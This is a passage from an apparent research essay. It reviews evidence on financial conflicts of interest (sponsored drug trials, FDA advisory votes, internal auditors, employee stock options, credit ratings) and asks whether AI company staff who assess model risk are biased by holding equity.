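The Cochrane reviewers also used standard criteria to check how well researchers had run the trials. These included whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, followed everyone up and reported the outcomes they had planned. Sponsored trials did no worse than others on any of these criteria, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias, according to Medical Xpress (2017). The reviewers listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study that still passes these checks, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions.

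A sponsor can favour its own drug by choosing a weak comparator. Helle Krogh Johansen and Peter Gøtzsche (1999) found this problem in trials that compared the antifungal drug fluconazole with an older drug, amphotericin B, in cancer patients. Most of the patients on amphotericin B swallowed it, although the gut absorbs it poorly and doctors normally give it into a vein. Even perfect randomisation would not have removed fluconazole's unfair advantage. The choice of dose can also bias a trial, since a rival drug looks less effective if patients take too little of it and less safe if they take too much.

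Sponsors also choose which trials to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published as if their results were positive, and 3 were published as negative. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all 74 to be so. Even if every published trial scored well on a checklist, the scores would not account for the unpublished trials.

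In the six papers that Cochrane combined, sponsored trials were also less likely than independent trials to have conclusions that agreed with their results (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). Someone who reads only the conclusions of a sponsored trial can therefore get a better impression of the product than the data support.

Researchers can also measure the wrong thing in good faith. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s cardiologists tested drugs by whether they suppressed the extra beats. Suppression was a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In 1989, a large, publicly funded trial that counted deaths reported that 7.7 per cent of patients taking either of two such drugs had died, compared with 3.0 per cent of those taking a placebo.

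Holman and Bruner drew on the history of these heart drugs for their model. Every scientist in it stays honest, so an investigation of individuals would find no corruption, but a company's money helps the methods that suit its product to spread. A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. It assumes that half the laboratories in a field count extra heartbeats and half count deaths, and that funding makes the first half 1.5 times as productive. If each generation's jobs go to the two groups in proportion to how much they published, the heartbeat laboratories hold 60 per cent of jobs after one generation and 88 per cent after five.

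### Personal ties and shares

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, tried to separate company funding, which goes to an institution, from fees and shares, which go to individuals. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in leading clinical journals in 2013 and looked up the first and last authors, who usually take the main decisions. They searched these authors' disclosures, other publications, patents and a public database of payments to doctors. Of the 397 investigators, 58 per cent had a financial tie to the drug's manufacturer. The search found ties for 34 people who had not declared them in the paper despite having the opportunity to do so.

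Among trials whose lead investigators had a financial tie, 78 per cent were positive, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. After adjusting for funding source, Ahn and colleagues found an odds ratio of 3.57 (confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). Odds are the number of positive trials divided by the number of negative ones, so this does not mean that positive results were 3.57 times as common. Adjusting also for sample size, type of comparator and other features barely changed the figure.

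Ahn and colleagues found no association between industry funding itself and results after adjusting for personal ties. Andreas Lundh, the Cochrane review's lead author, called this unexpected in an editorial that Applied Clinical Trials summarised. One reason for caution is that Ahn and colleagues counted any amount of industry money as industry funding, grouping trials that a company ran itself with trials that it only helped to pay for.

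Ahn and colleagues found that a tenth of the investigators owned shares, but did not report results for shares separately. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) reports them separately for 509 trials from three major journals, along with results for the other kinds of tie that authors had declared. At least one author owned shares in the funding company in 81 trials, and 75 per cent of those favoured the new treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the other trials. Fees, grants and employment were also associated with favourable results when each was examined alone, but only share ownership remained so in a model that included all the ties and the source of funding.

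| Authors' tie to industry | Trials | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 81 | 4.54 | 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86) |
| Employment | 126 | 2.86 | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.96) |
| Grants | 182 | 2.05 | 1.35 (0.74 to 2.45) |
| Personal fees | 200 | 1.85 | 0.89 (0.48 to 1.64) |

This is the closest result in medicine to the case of an AI assessor with equity. A plausible reason for it is that a good result can raise the share price, whereas a fee for running a trial is the same whatever the trial finds. But companies had paid the whole cost of 74 of the 81 trials with shareholding authors, and most company-funded trials had company employees among their authors, so many of the shareholders were probably employees. A statistical model has trouble separating the effects of ties that usually occur together, and the researchers urged caution. They also relied on what authors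 chose to declare, and they noted that an earlier study of heart trials had found no link with shares.

A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results were favourable in 91.5 per cent of trials with an industry-affiliated author and 78.8 per cent of those without. The comparison did not adjust for share ownership, so it does not settle whether employment matters by itself.

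### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

The best-known case of a researcher's shares coming under suspicion began with the death of 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger on 17 September 1999. Gelsinger had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and diet. He volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania and died from complications of the modified virus that carried the gene (Wilson, 2009, *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*). James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, and his immediate family held a 30 per cent non-voting stake in Genovo, a company that stood to gain from the institute's research. The university held 3.2 per cent. Genovo provided more than $4 million a year, about a fifth of the institute's budget.

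Investigators found serious faults in the trial. The volunteers' consent form did not mention that monkeys had died in related experiments, and the researchers had been slow to report side effects in earlier patients. In January 2000 the FDA suspended all eight of the institute's gene therapy trials, according to Halim, in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*. Later that year another company bought Genovo, and Wilson received shares worth about $13.5 million. He told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000) in a prepared statement that he had no part in the decision to merge, and he has since maintained that he made much less than that.

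Nobody showed that the shares caused any of these faults. The university and the researchers later settled with the federal government without admitting wrongdoing. Scientific ambition or a wish to help patients could have led to the same mistakes, and no one could rerun the trial under a director who owned no shares. The case did establish that the university knew about the stake and allowed the arrangement to continue. Jesse's father wrote in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent* that the university's conflict-of-interest committee had "basically ignored" the conflicts, and that this led to "a blindness on the part of all parties". He added that these were not bad men. His account resembles what psychologists call motivated reasoning, but he was a grieving parent describing what he believed had happened, so it is not independent evidence of the mechanism.

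### Guidelines and votes

Clinical trials produce numbers, but medical advice leaves more to the writer's judgment, as an AI risk report does. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of four kinds of document in which experts interpret other people's research. It calculated how much more often these documents recommended a drug or device when their writers had financial conflicts of interest.

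| Kind of document | Number pooled | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

None of the four results was statistically significant by itself. The combined result was significant, but the researchers decided to combine the documents only after they had begun the study. They also judged that 15 of their 21 source studies compared documents that could differ for other reasons, such as covering different drugs. The estimate was highest for opinion pieces, where writers have the most freedom. This fits the idea that discretion allows bias, but the estimate's interval is too wide to confirm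 it.

Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between kinds of financial tie, or between documents where most authors had ties and documents where few did. This counts mildly against singling out shares, although they had little data for either comparison. One study also examined a non-financial interest and found that guideline panels with a radiologist recommended routine breast cancer screening about twice as often as panels without one. However, it covered only 12 guidelines, and radiologists also earn money from screening.

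Votes on the FDA's advisory committees show individual judgment more clearly, because several outside experts hear the evidence on a drug and vote on the same question. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial interest was in the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). For those who had served on that company's advisory board and no competitor's, the odds ratio was 4.97. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none (odds ratio 1.16, well within chance).

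If a member without a conflict of interest would vote for the company half the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that a conflicted member would do so about 60 per cent of the time, and a ratio of 4.97 means about 83 per cent. Later, on a panel that AJMC reported, Pham-Kanter gave a similar rise, from 50 to 85 per cent, for members with an advisory role or "some kind of financial or ownership stake". That figure combines shares with other close ties, so it does not isolate the effect of ownership.

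Cooper and Golec (2019) reached a different conclusion from votes on the same kind of committee. Using the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, they found a consistent but weak tendency for conflicted members to vote for approval. On a broader measure, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. An expert's knowledge predicted votes better than money did. After an act of Congress in effect excluded conflicted members, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased, both unintended effects. The FDA can still waive the exclusion when it needs someone's expertise, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

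### The objection that association is not bias

Thomas Stossel, a Harvard haematologist, and Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist who wrote a series on the subject for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, argued that critics of industry read too much into associations like these. Companies drop most candidate drugs early and pay for large trials of the ones that look likely to work, so their trials ought to succeed more often. They also hire the leading experts, who may think well of a drug because they understand it. Advisers with industry ties publish more and win more public grants than other advisers. On this view, rules against ties deprive patients of new treatments and good advice.

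The studies of Ahn and colleagues and of Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado cannot refute this argument. Both compared trials of different drugs, and a company with a promising drug has the money and the motive to sign up consultants and grant shares. Most of the Cochrane comparisons have the same weakness.

Head-to-head trials are harder for the critics to explain. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and in 90 per cent of those with a company sponsor, the abstract favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could favour either one, depending on which company sponsored them. Good selection of drugs cannot explain this, or why sponsored trials' conclusions are more favourable than their results, since a better drug should improve the results as well.

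A stricter approach compares company-funded and independent trials that asked the same question. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues, in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, built a database for such comparisons because they recognised that earlier studies often had a risk of confounding. A preliminary analysis of its largest dataset found a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) between the two groups' odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means that company-funded trials found a larger benefit. For example, if independent trials found that a drug reduced the odds of a heart attack by 20%, company-funded trials would typically find a reduction of about 28%. Company-funded trials still exaggerate benefits in this comparison, but by much less than an odds ratio of 3.57 might suggest.

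The FDA votes are partial evidence against the argument about experts. Members of a committee judge the same drug on the same evidence, so the drug's promise cannot by itself explain why they vote differently. If companies simply hired the best people, the experts whom several companies wanted should have been the most favourable, but they voted like everyone else. A company may, however, prefer advisers who already like its product, in which case the votes would reflect opinions that came before the money. This makes little difference to patients, since the committee leans towards the company either way, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, because removing the money would not remove those opinions. AI companies may face the same difficulty with assessors who joined because they already trusted their employer to be careful.

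### What carries over to AI assessments

These mechanisms carry over fairly directly to assessments of AI models. A biologist's choice of how skilfully to prompt a model is much like the choice of dose in a drug trial. A test of how well a model answers questions about pathogens is a surrogate endpoint for what an amateur could do with its help. A retired test resembles an unpublished trial if staff looked harder for its faults because of its results. Someone could check the method of each test in a system card and find nothing wrong, as the Cochrane reviewers mostly did with trials.

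In-house control of data is also familiar in medicine. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials in *The Lancet* and found that academic authors had entered the data independently in only one. A drug company nonetheless works under checks that AI companies mostly lack:

- Researchers usually register a trial and its main outcome before they begin, and 94 per cent of the trials that Ahn and colleagues sampled had a registration. A later change of outcome is then visible to anyone who looks. Anthropic, by contrast, interpreted its published threshold for novel weapons in the middle of an assessment.
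- The FDA can see detailed data from every trial in an application, including those the company never publishes, which is how Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials. The public sees far less, and among the 409 highly cited industry trials, others could get the data for only five. But no regulator routinely holds a record of every test that an AI company has run on a model.
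- A drug trial has a fixed endpoint, such as deaths within a year, and two honest researchers will count the same number. Whether the risk from a model is "very low" depends on who is judging.

Bias appeared in medicine despite these checks, so there is little reason to expect less of it in AI companies' assessments, where the checks are missing. However, the size of the effect in medicine cannot be applied to AI. Medical studies mostly measured exaggerated benefits, not understated dangers, and there is no large group of independent assessments of the same unreleased models to compare with the companies' own. Several AI companies have also recruited many people who fear the technology, whereas drug companies do not normally recruit researchers who fear the drug.

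Votes by FDA advisers are the closest comparison to a single assessor's judgment, and they suggest that whether a financial tie is exclusive may matter as much as whether it exists. An expert who advises five drug companies has no particular reason to want one of them to win. An employee with unvested shares in one AI company is tied to that company alone and cannot balance that tie by working for its rivals.

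## Evidence from auditors, analysts and employee shareholders

Researchers in accounting and finance have studied people whose position is closer to an AI assessor's than a doctor's is, because many of them work for the company they judge and own part of it. Companies record the equity they grant, so researchers can often measure these stakes without relying on what people declare. But companies usually decide how much each person gets for reasons that also affect behaviour in other ways, so people with larger stakes usually differ from those with smaller ones in other respects too.

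### Google's prediction markets

In April 2005 Google opened internal *prediction markets*, in which employees traded securities that paid out if a stated event happened. A price of 46 per cent meant roughly that traders gave the event a 46 per cent chance. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed the trades of 1,463 employees up to September 2007, on questions such as how many users Gmail would have and whether a project would finish on time. Employees traded in play money, which Google converted into tickets for a quarterly raffle with $10,000 in prizes. They therefore had a small incentive to be accurate and no incentive to be optimistic, unless they wanted to impress managers who could see the prices.

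Traders nonetheless overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. In markets with two possible outcomes, the good one traded at 46 per cent on average but happened only about 20 per cent of the time. The bias appeared only where Google's own staff largely controlled the outcome, as with deadlines and office openings, and not in forecasts of demand for the company's products.

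In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) found that people working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet that it would succeed. New employees were also optimistic. Other knowledgeable employees, with less reason to be biased, tended to bet against them, and the optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. This is close to the arrangement Merton had in mind, since a colleague who spotted an inflated price gained by correcting it. But the traders learned the right answer within three months, which people who assess rare dangers seldom do.

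The optimism also moved with Google's share price. When the shares rose 2 per cent, roughly a typical daily movement, prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher than on an average day. The effect was gone two days later. Real news about the company's prospects should have had a lasting effect, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attributed the change to mood. Salary, career prospects and friendships are unlikely to explain it, because they hardly change overnight. But the researchers did not connect each trader's optimism to how many shares the trader owned.

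In *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz analyzed Google's personnel records and found that employees reported more job satisfaction on days when the share price rose. The effect was larger for employees with larger stock grants, who reacted more strongly to Google's shares but not to the stock market as a whole. However, Google had chosen the size of the grants, and the researchers acknowledged that people who received large ones might have been more sensitive anyway. They tested this with a personality questionnaire and found almost no relation between emotional stability and grant size.

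The effect on judgment is less clear. On days when the shares rose, employees gave slightly lower marks to job candidates and colleagues' new ideas. A typical rise reduced an engineering candidate's chance of passing a round of interviews by about 0.8 percentage points. Candidates did worse after a rise if their interviewers held more equity, but individual interview scores and ratings of ideas showed no such pattern. A rising share price thus made employees more hopeful about the company and more critical of other things. An assessor might therefore be more willing to believe that the company will finish its safeguards on time, and more critical of a colleague's draft.

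### Stock options and whistleblowing

The prediction markets concerned what employees believed, but an assessor also has to decide whether to speak up. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies that misstated their accounts gave ordinary staff more options, and whether those options kept staff quiet. They used shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011, covering 784 cases at 663 American companies. Posner (2016) gives the averages:

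| Options granted to ordinary staff | Share of the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Before the misreporting began | 2.17% |
| During the misreporting | 2.49% |
| After it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| During the misreporting, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| During the misreporting, where no employee did | 2.44% |

The suggested motive is that exposing the inflated profits would lower the share price and make the options worth much less. One of the researchers told the Wall Street Journal that companies were in effect paying employees not to speak up.

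Call and colleagues conceded that their evidence was circumstantial, because they could not observe why any employee kept quiet. Sloan, in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects. The averages in the table could also reflect company age and size, because young, small companies tend to give staff a larger share of their stock and have fewer employees who might report a fraud and fewer journalists watching them. The sample also includes only companies that faced lawsuits. If options kept everyone quiet at some companies, those frauds may never have come to light, and the real effect could be larger than Call and colleagues found.

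*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* discusses both the argument that owning shares makes people careful and the evidence against it, including an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) on unrestricted stock. For fraud, the argument is strongest when an employee thinks the truth will come out anyway.

A whistleblower on accounting fraud can also receive a reward to offset the loss. Since August 2011, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) programme has paid eligible whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties the SEC collects. An assessor who warns that a model is unsafe usually gets no comparable reward unless the company has also broken securities law.

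Ordinary employees can also raise reported profits without manipulating the accounting entries. A company can cut research spending, or offer discounts in December to bring forward sales it would have made in January. Accountants call this *real activities* earnings management. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that it increased when companies gave staff more options, whereas manipulation of the accounting entries did not. The link was weaker at closely monitored companies. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), they suggest that monitors look harder at financial reports when staff receive a lot of equity, which may be why the manipulation took another form. If something similar happened at an AI company, assessors would record every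 score honestly but put less effort into drawing out what the model can do, and a reviewer who checked only the scores would not notice.

### Internal auditors

*Internal auditors* are employees who check their own company's controls and records. Of the professions in this literature, theirs is the most like an assessor's. *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) notes that an external auditor, who works for an outside firm, breaches the independence rules by owning stock in the company it audits. No such rule stops internal auditors from having a financial stake in their company's success. In a North American survey of 1,600 internal auditors, about half of the chief audit executives received bonuses based on profit or revenue (FM magazine, *Internal auditors' job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds*, 2014). The survey's conclusion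 was that these bonuses did not compromise objectivity, but it relied on the auditors' assessments of themselves. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own bias.

Arnold Schneider, an accounting researcher, used a better method to ask internal auditors whether they would extend their checks when circumstances called for it, even if the extra work might reduce the company's reported earnings. Few people would admit to holding back, so he used *randomised response*, which uses chance to hide each person's true answer. In a simple version, everyone tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads and answers honestly on tails. If 65 per cent answer yes, the researcher can infer that about 30 per cent have something to admit, without knowing who they are.

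A sizeable proportion of the auditors were reluctant to extend their checks, but neither incentive pay nor stock ownership made a difference. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that equity biases people who check their own employer. But Schneider did not assign the stock at random, and the technique makes the estimates less precise. With the coin in the example, the margin of error is about twice as large as if people answered openly, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of stock ownership.

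Two later studies found an effect, though neither measured it well. *The effect of incentive-based compensation on internal auditors' perceptions of objectivity* (Mohd Hanafi @ Omar, 2015) describes an experiment in Australia and Malaysia. Internal auditors saw bonuses tied to company performance as a threat to objectivity, and bonuses tied to an auditor's own performance as less of one. The experiment did not examine their work. *CAE Remuneration and Financial Reporting Quality* (2021) covers 219 companies listed in the UK. Objectivity and the quality of the accounts were lower where the chief audit executive's pay depended on company performance, and higher where a board committee, rather than the chief executive, approved that pay. But companies that don't tie their chief auditor's pay to company performance and that have a committee approve it are probably careful in other ways, which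 could explain the better accounts.

External auditors believe that such pay matters. They often save time by relying on internal auditors' work, but they bear the consequences if that work is wrong. Dezoort, Houston and Peters (2001), in *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role on External Auditors' Planning*, gave 76 external auditors descriptions of an internal audit department and varied whether its staff received a fixed salary or incentive pay. The external auditors relied less on staff with incentive pay and planned more hours of their own, but only for valuing inventory, which involves judgment. For routine tests of controls, the form of pay made no difference. An outside reviewer of a system card could likewise spend little time on an automatic score and a lot on the decision that a model falls short of a threshold.

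Audit fees show the same distrust outside the laboratory. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?*, found that external auditors charged more when the internal auditors' pay depended on company performance, especially when they were paid in stock or options. This shows that other professionals with their own money at risk trust such work less, at least when the pay includes equity, but it does not prove that the internal auditors were biased.

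Internal auditors can lose objectivity even if they own no shares in their employer. *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues) describes earlier work by Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), who found that internal auditors were less objective when they expected promotion into management. Someone who assesses their employer's AI models and hopes to lead a product team is in the same position.

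Other motives can counteract financial incentives. *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, a thesis at Emory University, describes an experiment in which some auditors were first prompted to think about what they found rewarding in the job itself. Compared with the other auditors, they then looked for more information that contradicted the conclusion their incentives favoured, and judged the information they found to be less supportive of that conclusion. Concern about AI may have a similar effect on assessors, though the experiment suggests that such a motive helps most when it is fresh in mind.

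Researchers know less about other employees who are supposed to restrain a company. Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam, in *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015), found that companies with highly paid chief lawyers had more aggressive accounting. By contrast, Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), found that American banks took fewer extreme risks when they had stronger risk management, measured partly by the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Neither team separated equity from other pay.

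### An experiment with stock-like pay

Magilke and colleagues did vary stock-like pay by itself. They studied the audit committee, the part of a company's board that hires and oversees the external auditor. Regulators do not want auditors to own the company's stock, but many people think committee members should, to align their interests with shareholders'. In a laboratory market, the researchers gave some committee members only cash, some a bonus tied to current shareholders' wealth, and some a bonus tied to future shareholders' wealth.

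Members paid only in cash were the most objective. Those whose bonus depended on current shareholders favoured reports that helped current shareholders at the expense of future ones, and those whose bonus depended on future shareholders did the reverse. Because the bias changed direction with the bonus, general optimism or a habit of siding with management cannot explain it.

Equity therefore aligned the committee members with one group of shareholders, not with everyone who relied on the accounts. The public that bears the risk of an AI model matches neither group. The experiment is limited because the participants had no colleagues, no career at the company and no cause they believed in. They may also have taken the bonus as an instruction, which would produce deliberate favouritism rather than the honest error Kunda described.

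### Analysts and credit ratings

People who judge a company can have a stake in it without working for it. An investment bank that *underwrites* a company's first public share sale earns fees for organising it, and the bank's own analysts often go on to recommend the shares. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Michaely and Womack compared these analysts' "buy" recommendations with those of analysts at uninvolved banks, for companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. The shares recommended by the underwriters' analysts performed worse before the recommendation, on the day and afterwards.

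Weak analysts at the underwriting banks could have produced the same result, so Michaely and Womack also compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. At 12 of the 14 brokerage firms they examined, the recommendations of other banks' clients did better. Selection could still explain this difference, because a company planning to sell shares may choose the bank whose analysts already like it most. In that case, the analysts were too optimistic before the bank earned any fee.

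Credit ratings provide a cleaner test. Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its corporate bond ratings, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. S&P then began to charge issuers as well. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the change. S&P had been the stricter agency, but once issuers paid, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, which were those with higher expected fees or issuers with weaker credit.

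Comparing ratings of the same bonds removes differences between issuers, and using Moody's as a benchmark removes changes that affected the whole bond market. But the study covers only one switch by one agency, and S&P might have become more lenient for some other reason at the same time. The switch also affected the agency's income, not its employees' savings, so it is better evidence about who should pay an external reviewer than about whether assessors should own shares. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, later used random assignment to study the question of who should pay.

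### Executives and their accounts

Chief executives hold the largest stakes, and researchers disagree about whether those stakes lead to worse accounts. Bergstresser and Philippon, in *CEO Incentives and Earnings Management* (2006), measured how much of a chief executive's pay depended on the share price. They took the gain from a 1 per cent rise in the price and divided it by the sum of that gain, salary and bonus:

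incentive ratio = gain from a 1% rise / (gain from a 1% rise + salary + bonus)

A biologist with $8.3 million in RSUs gains $83,000 from a 1 per cent rise in her employer's share price. If her salary is $300,000 and she has no bonus, the ratio of that gain to the sum of the gain, salary and bonus is 83/383, or about 22 per cent.

Bergstresser and Philippon compared this ratio with the company's *accruals*, the part of reported profit that has not yet been received or paid in cash, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. Some accruals are normal, so researchers use a formula to predict them from facts such as sales growth, and treat the remainder as a sign of manipulation. The remainders were larger at companies where the chief executive had a higher ratio. In years with high accruals, chief executives also exercised an unusually large number of options, and they and other insiders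 sold large quantities of shares.

*Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) used propensity-score matching to pair chief executives who had strong equity incentives with others who had weaker ones but whose companies and circumstances made similar incentives likely. It found no positive link between equity incentives and accounting irregularities, such as restated accounts, shareholder lawsuits and SEC enforcement actions. It also found some evidence that irregularities were rarer where chief executives had more equity.

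An invented example shows how matching can make a link between equity and misreporting disappear. Suppose that 20 per cent of fast-growing companies misreport and 5 per cent of mature ones do, however much equity their chief executives hold. Suppose also that fast-growing companies employ 80 per cent of the chief executives with a lot of equity but only 20 per cent of those with little. Then 17 per cent of the companies in the high-equity group will misreport, compared with 8 per cent in the low-equity group, even though equity has no effect. Comparing fast-growing companies only with each other, and mature ones likewise, removes the difference. Matching works only for characteristics that researchers have measured, so it could miss an important one.

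The two teams also measured different things. Unexplained accruals include mild, legal adjustments and errors in the formula, which can be large at fast-growing companies. Lawsuits and enforcement actions pick up conduct serious enough for someone to notice. Both results could be right if equity encourages executives to shade the numbers but also makes them afraid of a scandal. A company that looked for bias among its assessors only by counting proven misconduct might miss those who shade their findings.

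The kind of equity also matters. In *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (2013), Armstrong, Larcker, Ormazabal and Taylor argued that executives who own a lot of stock gain from a higher price but dislike the extra risk that misreporting brings. Options reduce that dislike because the holder gains from a large rise in the price but can lose only the option in a large fall. They found that misreporting increased the more an executive's wealth gained from volatility, and that sensitivity to the share price added little after they accounted for this. On this evidence, options with a high exercise price would be worse for an assessor's judgment than RSUs of the same value.

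### Industry ties in AI research

Researchers have begun to count industry ties in AI research, mostly to see who works on what. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers and found that the field's ties to large technology companies had grown closer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once a model is in use, such as biased answers.

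A company's choice of research topics affects which dangers anyone looks for, but it does not show that its researchers reach more favourable answers to the same question. Neither team compared company and university findings on the same question. Researchers could do this by collecting published tests of the same model for the same danger and comparing results according to the authors' ties to the company, as medical researchers have done with trials. They would have trouble finding enough matching tests, since outsiders mostly test models after release.

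### Which studies come closest

No single study both resembles the AI case and has strong causal evidence. The table begins with the people most like an assessor.

| Study | Whose judgment | Resemblance to an assessor | Causal evidence | Does equity vary by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | Internal auditors checking their employer | Very close | Weak | No |
| *CAE Remuneration and Financial Reporting Quality* | Chief internal auditors | Very close | Weak | No |
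| Cowgill and Zitzewitz | Google staff forecasting Google's results | Close | Fairly strong for daily price changes, weak for size of holding | Partly |
| Call and colleagues | Staff deciding whether to report fraud | Close | Weak | No |
| Bergstresser and Philippon | Chief executives | Moderate | Weak | No |
| Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker | Chief executives | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Michaely and Womack | Analysts at underwriting banks | Moderate | Moderate | No, the stake is fees |
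| Jiang, Stanford and Xie | A rating agency | Distant | Fairly strong | No, the stake is fees |
| Magilke and colleagues | Laboratory audit committees | Distant | Strong | Yes |

Only the laboratory experiment separated the effect of equity from those of salary, loyalty and career, and it did so by leaving out loyalty and career. The Google studies come closest in a real workplace, because a daily change in the share price doesn't change an employee's job or friendships. But they measure how employees react to changes in the value of their shares, not the effect of owning shares.

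Loyalty may also be hard to separate from equity because equity can create it. Cappelli and Conyon (2011), in *Stock Option Exercise and Gift Exchange Relationships*, studied about 4,500 managers at a large company that gave everyone in the same occupational category the same option grant, so the managers' profits depended largely on the stock market. According to NCEO's *Research on the Behavioral Impact of Stock Options* (2011), exercising the options gave employees a sense of obligation to the company. If assessors feel the same, some of the loyalty that researchers would want to control for as a rival explanation is an effect of the shares.

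An AI company could adapt this design. Anthropic's value roughly tripled between February 2026 and its listing in November, so an assessor who joined in February with $1 million of RSUs would have held about $3 million at the listing. A colleague who joined just before the listing with the same grant would have gained almost nothing. The company could ask many such pairs to grade the same transcripts and see whether the assessors with larger gains were more lenient. The two people in each pair would have similar jobs, salaries and initial grants, but the earlier recruit would also have had nine more months to grow attached to the company.

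## Cash pay, divestment, donation pledges and disclosure

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about risks from AI, complained that nearly all staff at AI companies received much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Anyone whose job was to warn of danger therefore stood to lose a great deal of money by doing so. Scholl thought companies could avoid the conflict simply by paying these people in cash.

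His proposal concerns future pay. To deal with existing shareholdings, a company would have to get assessors to sell their shares, give them away or at least declare them.

### Cash pay and its critics

One of the best objections came from someone who ended up agreeing with Scholl. Colleagues may take the biologist's warning more seriously if they know that giving it has just reduced the value of her own shares. Economists call such a warning a *costly signal*. Assessors who are paid in the same way as everybody else may also seem like ordinary members of the company rather than a rival group of safety people, which could make colleagues readier to accept a decision that hurts them.

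But a costly signal works by discouraging some warnings. Suppose a graver finding would cost the biologist an expected $41,500, as in the earlier example, and she would give up $1 million of her own money to prevent a disaster. She gains by warning only if she thinks the warning has more than about a 4 per cent chance of preventing one. Her colleagues can infer from a warning that she thinks the chance is at least that high. But she would not warn them about a 3 per cent chance, which the company would presumably also want to know about.

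Speaking against one's own equity is a weaker signal outside the company, where few people can tell which statements help the share price. In a discussion of Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, a commenter noted that many people think AI companies warn of extinction because it is good for business. The commenter thought it better to have no stake when speaking to the public, but could imagine an employee persuading colleagues by pointing out that the right decision would hurt everyone's equity, including the speaker's.

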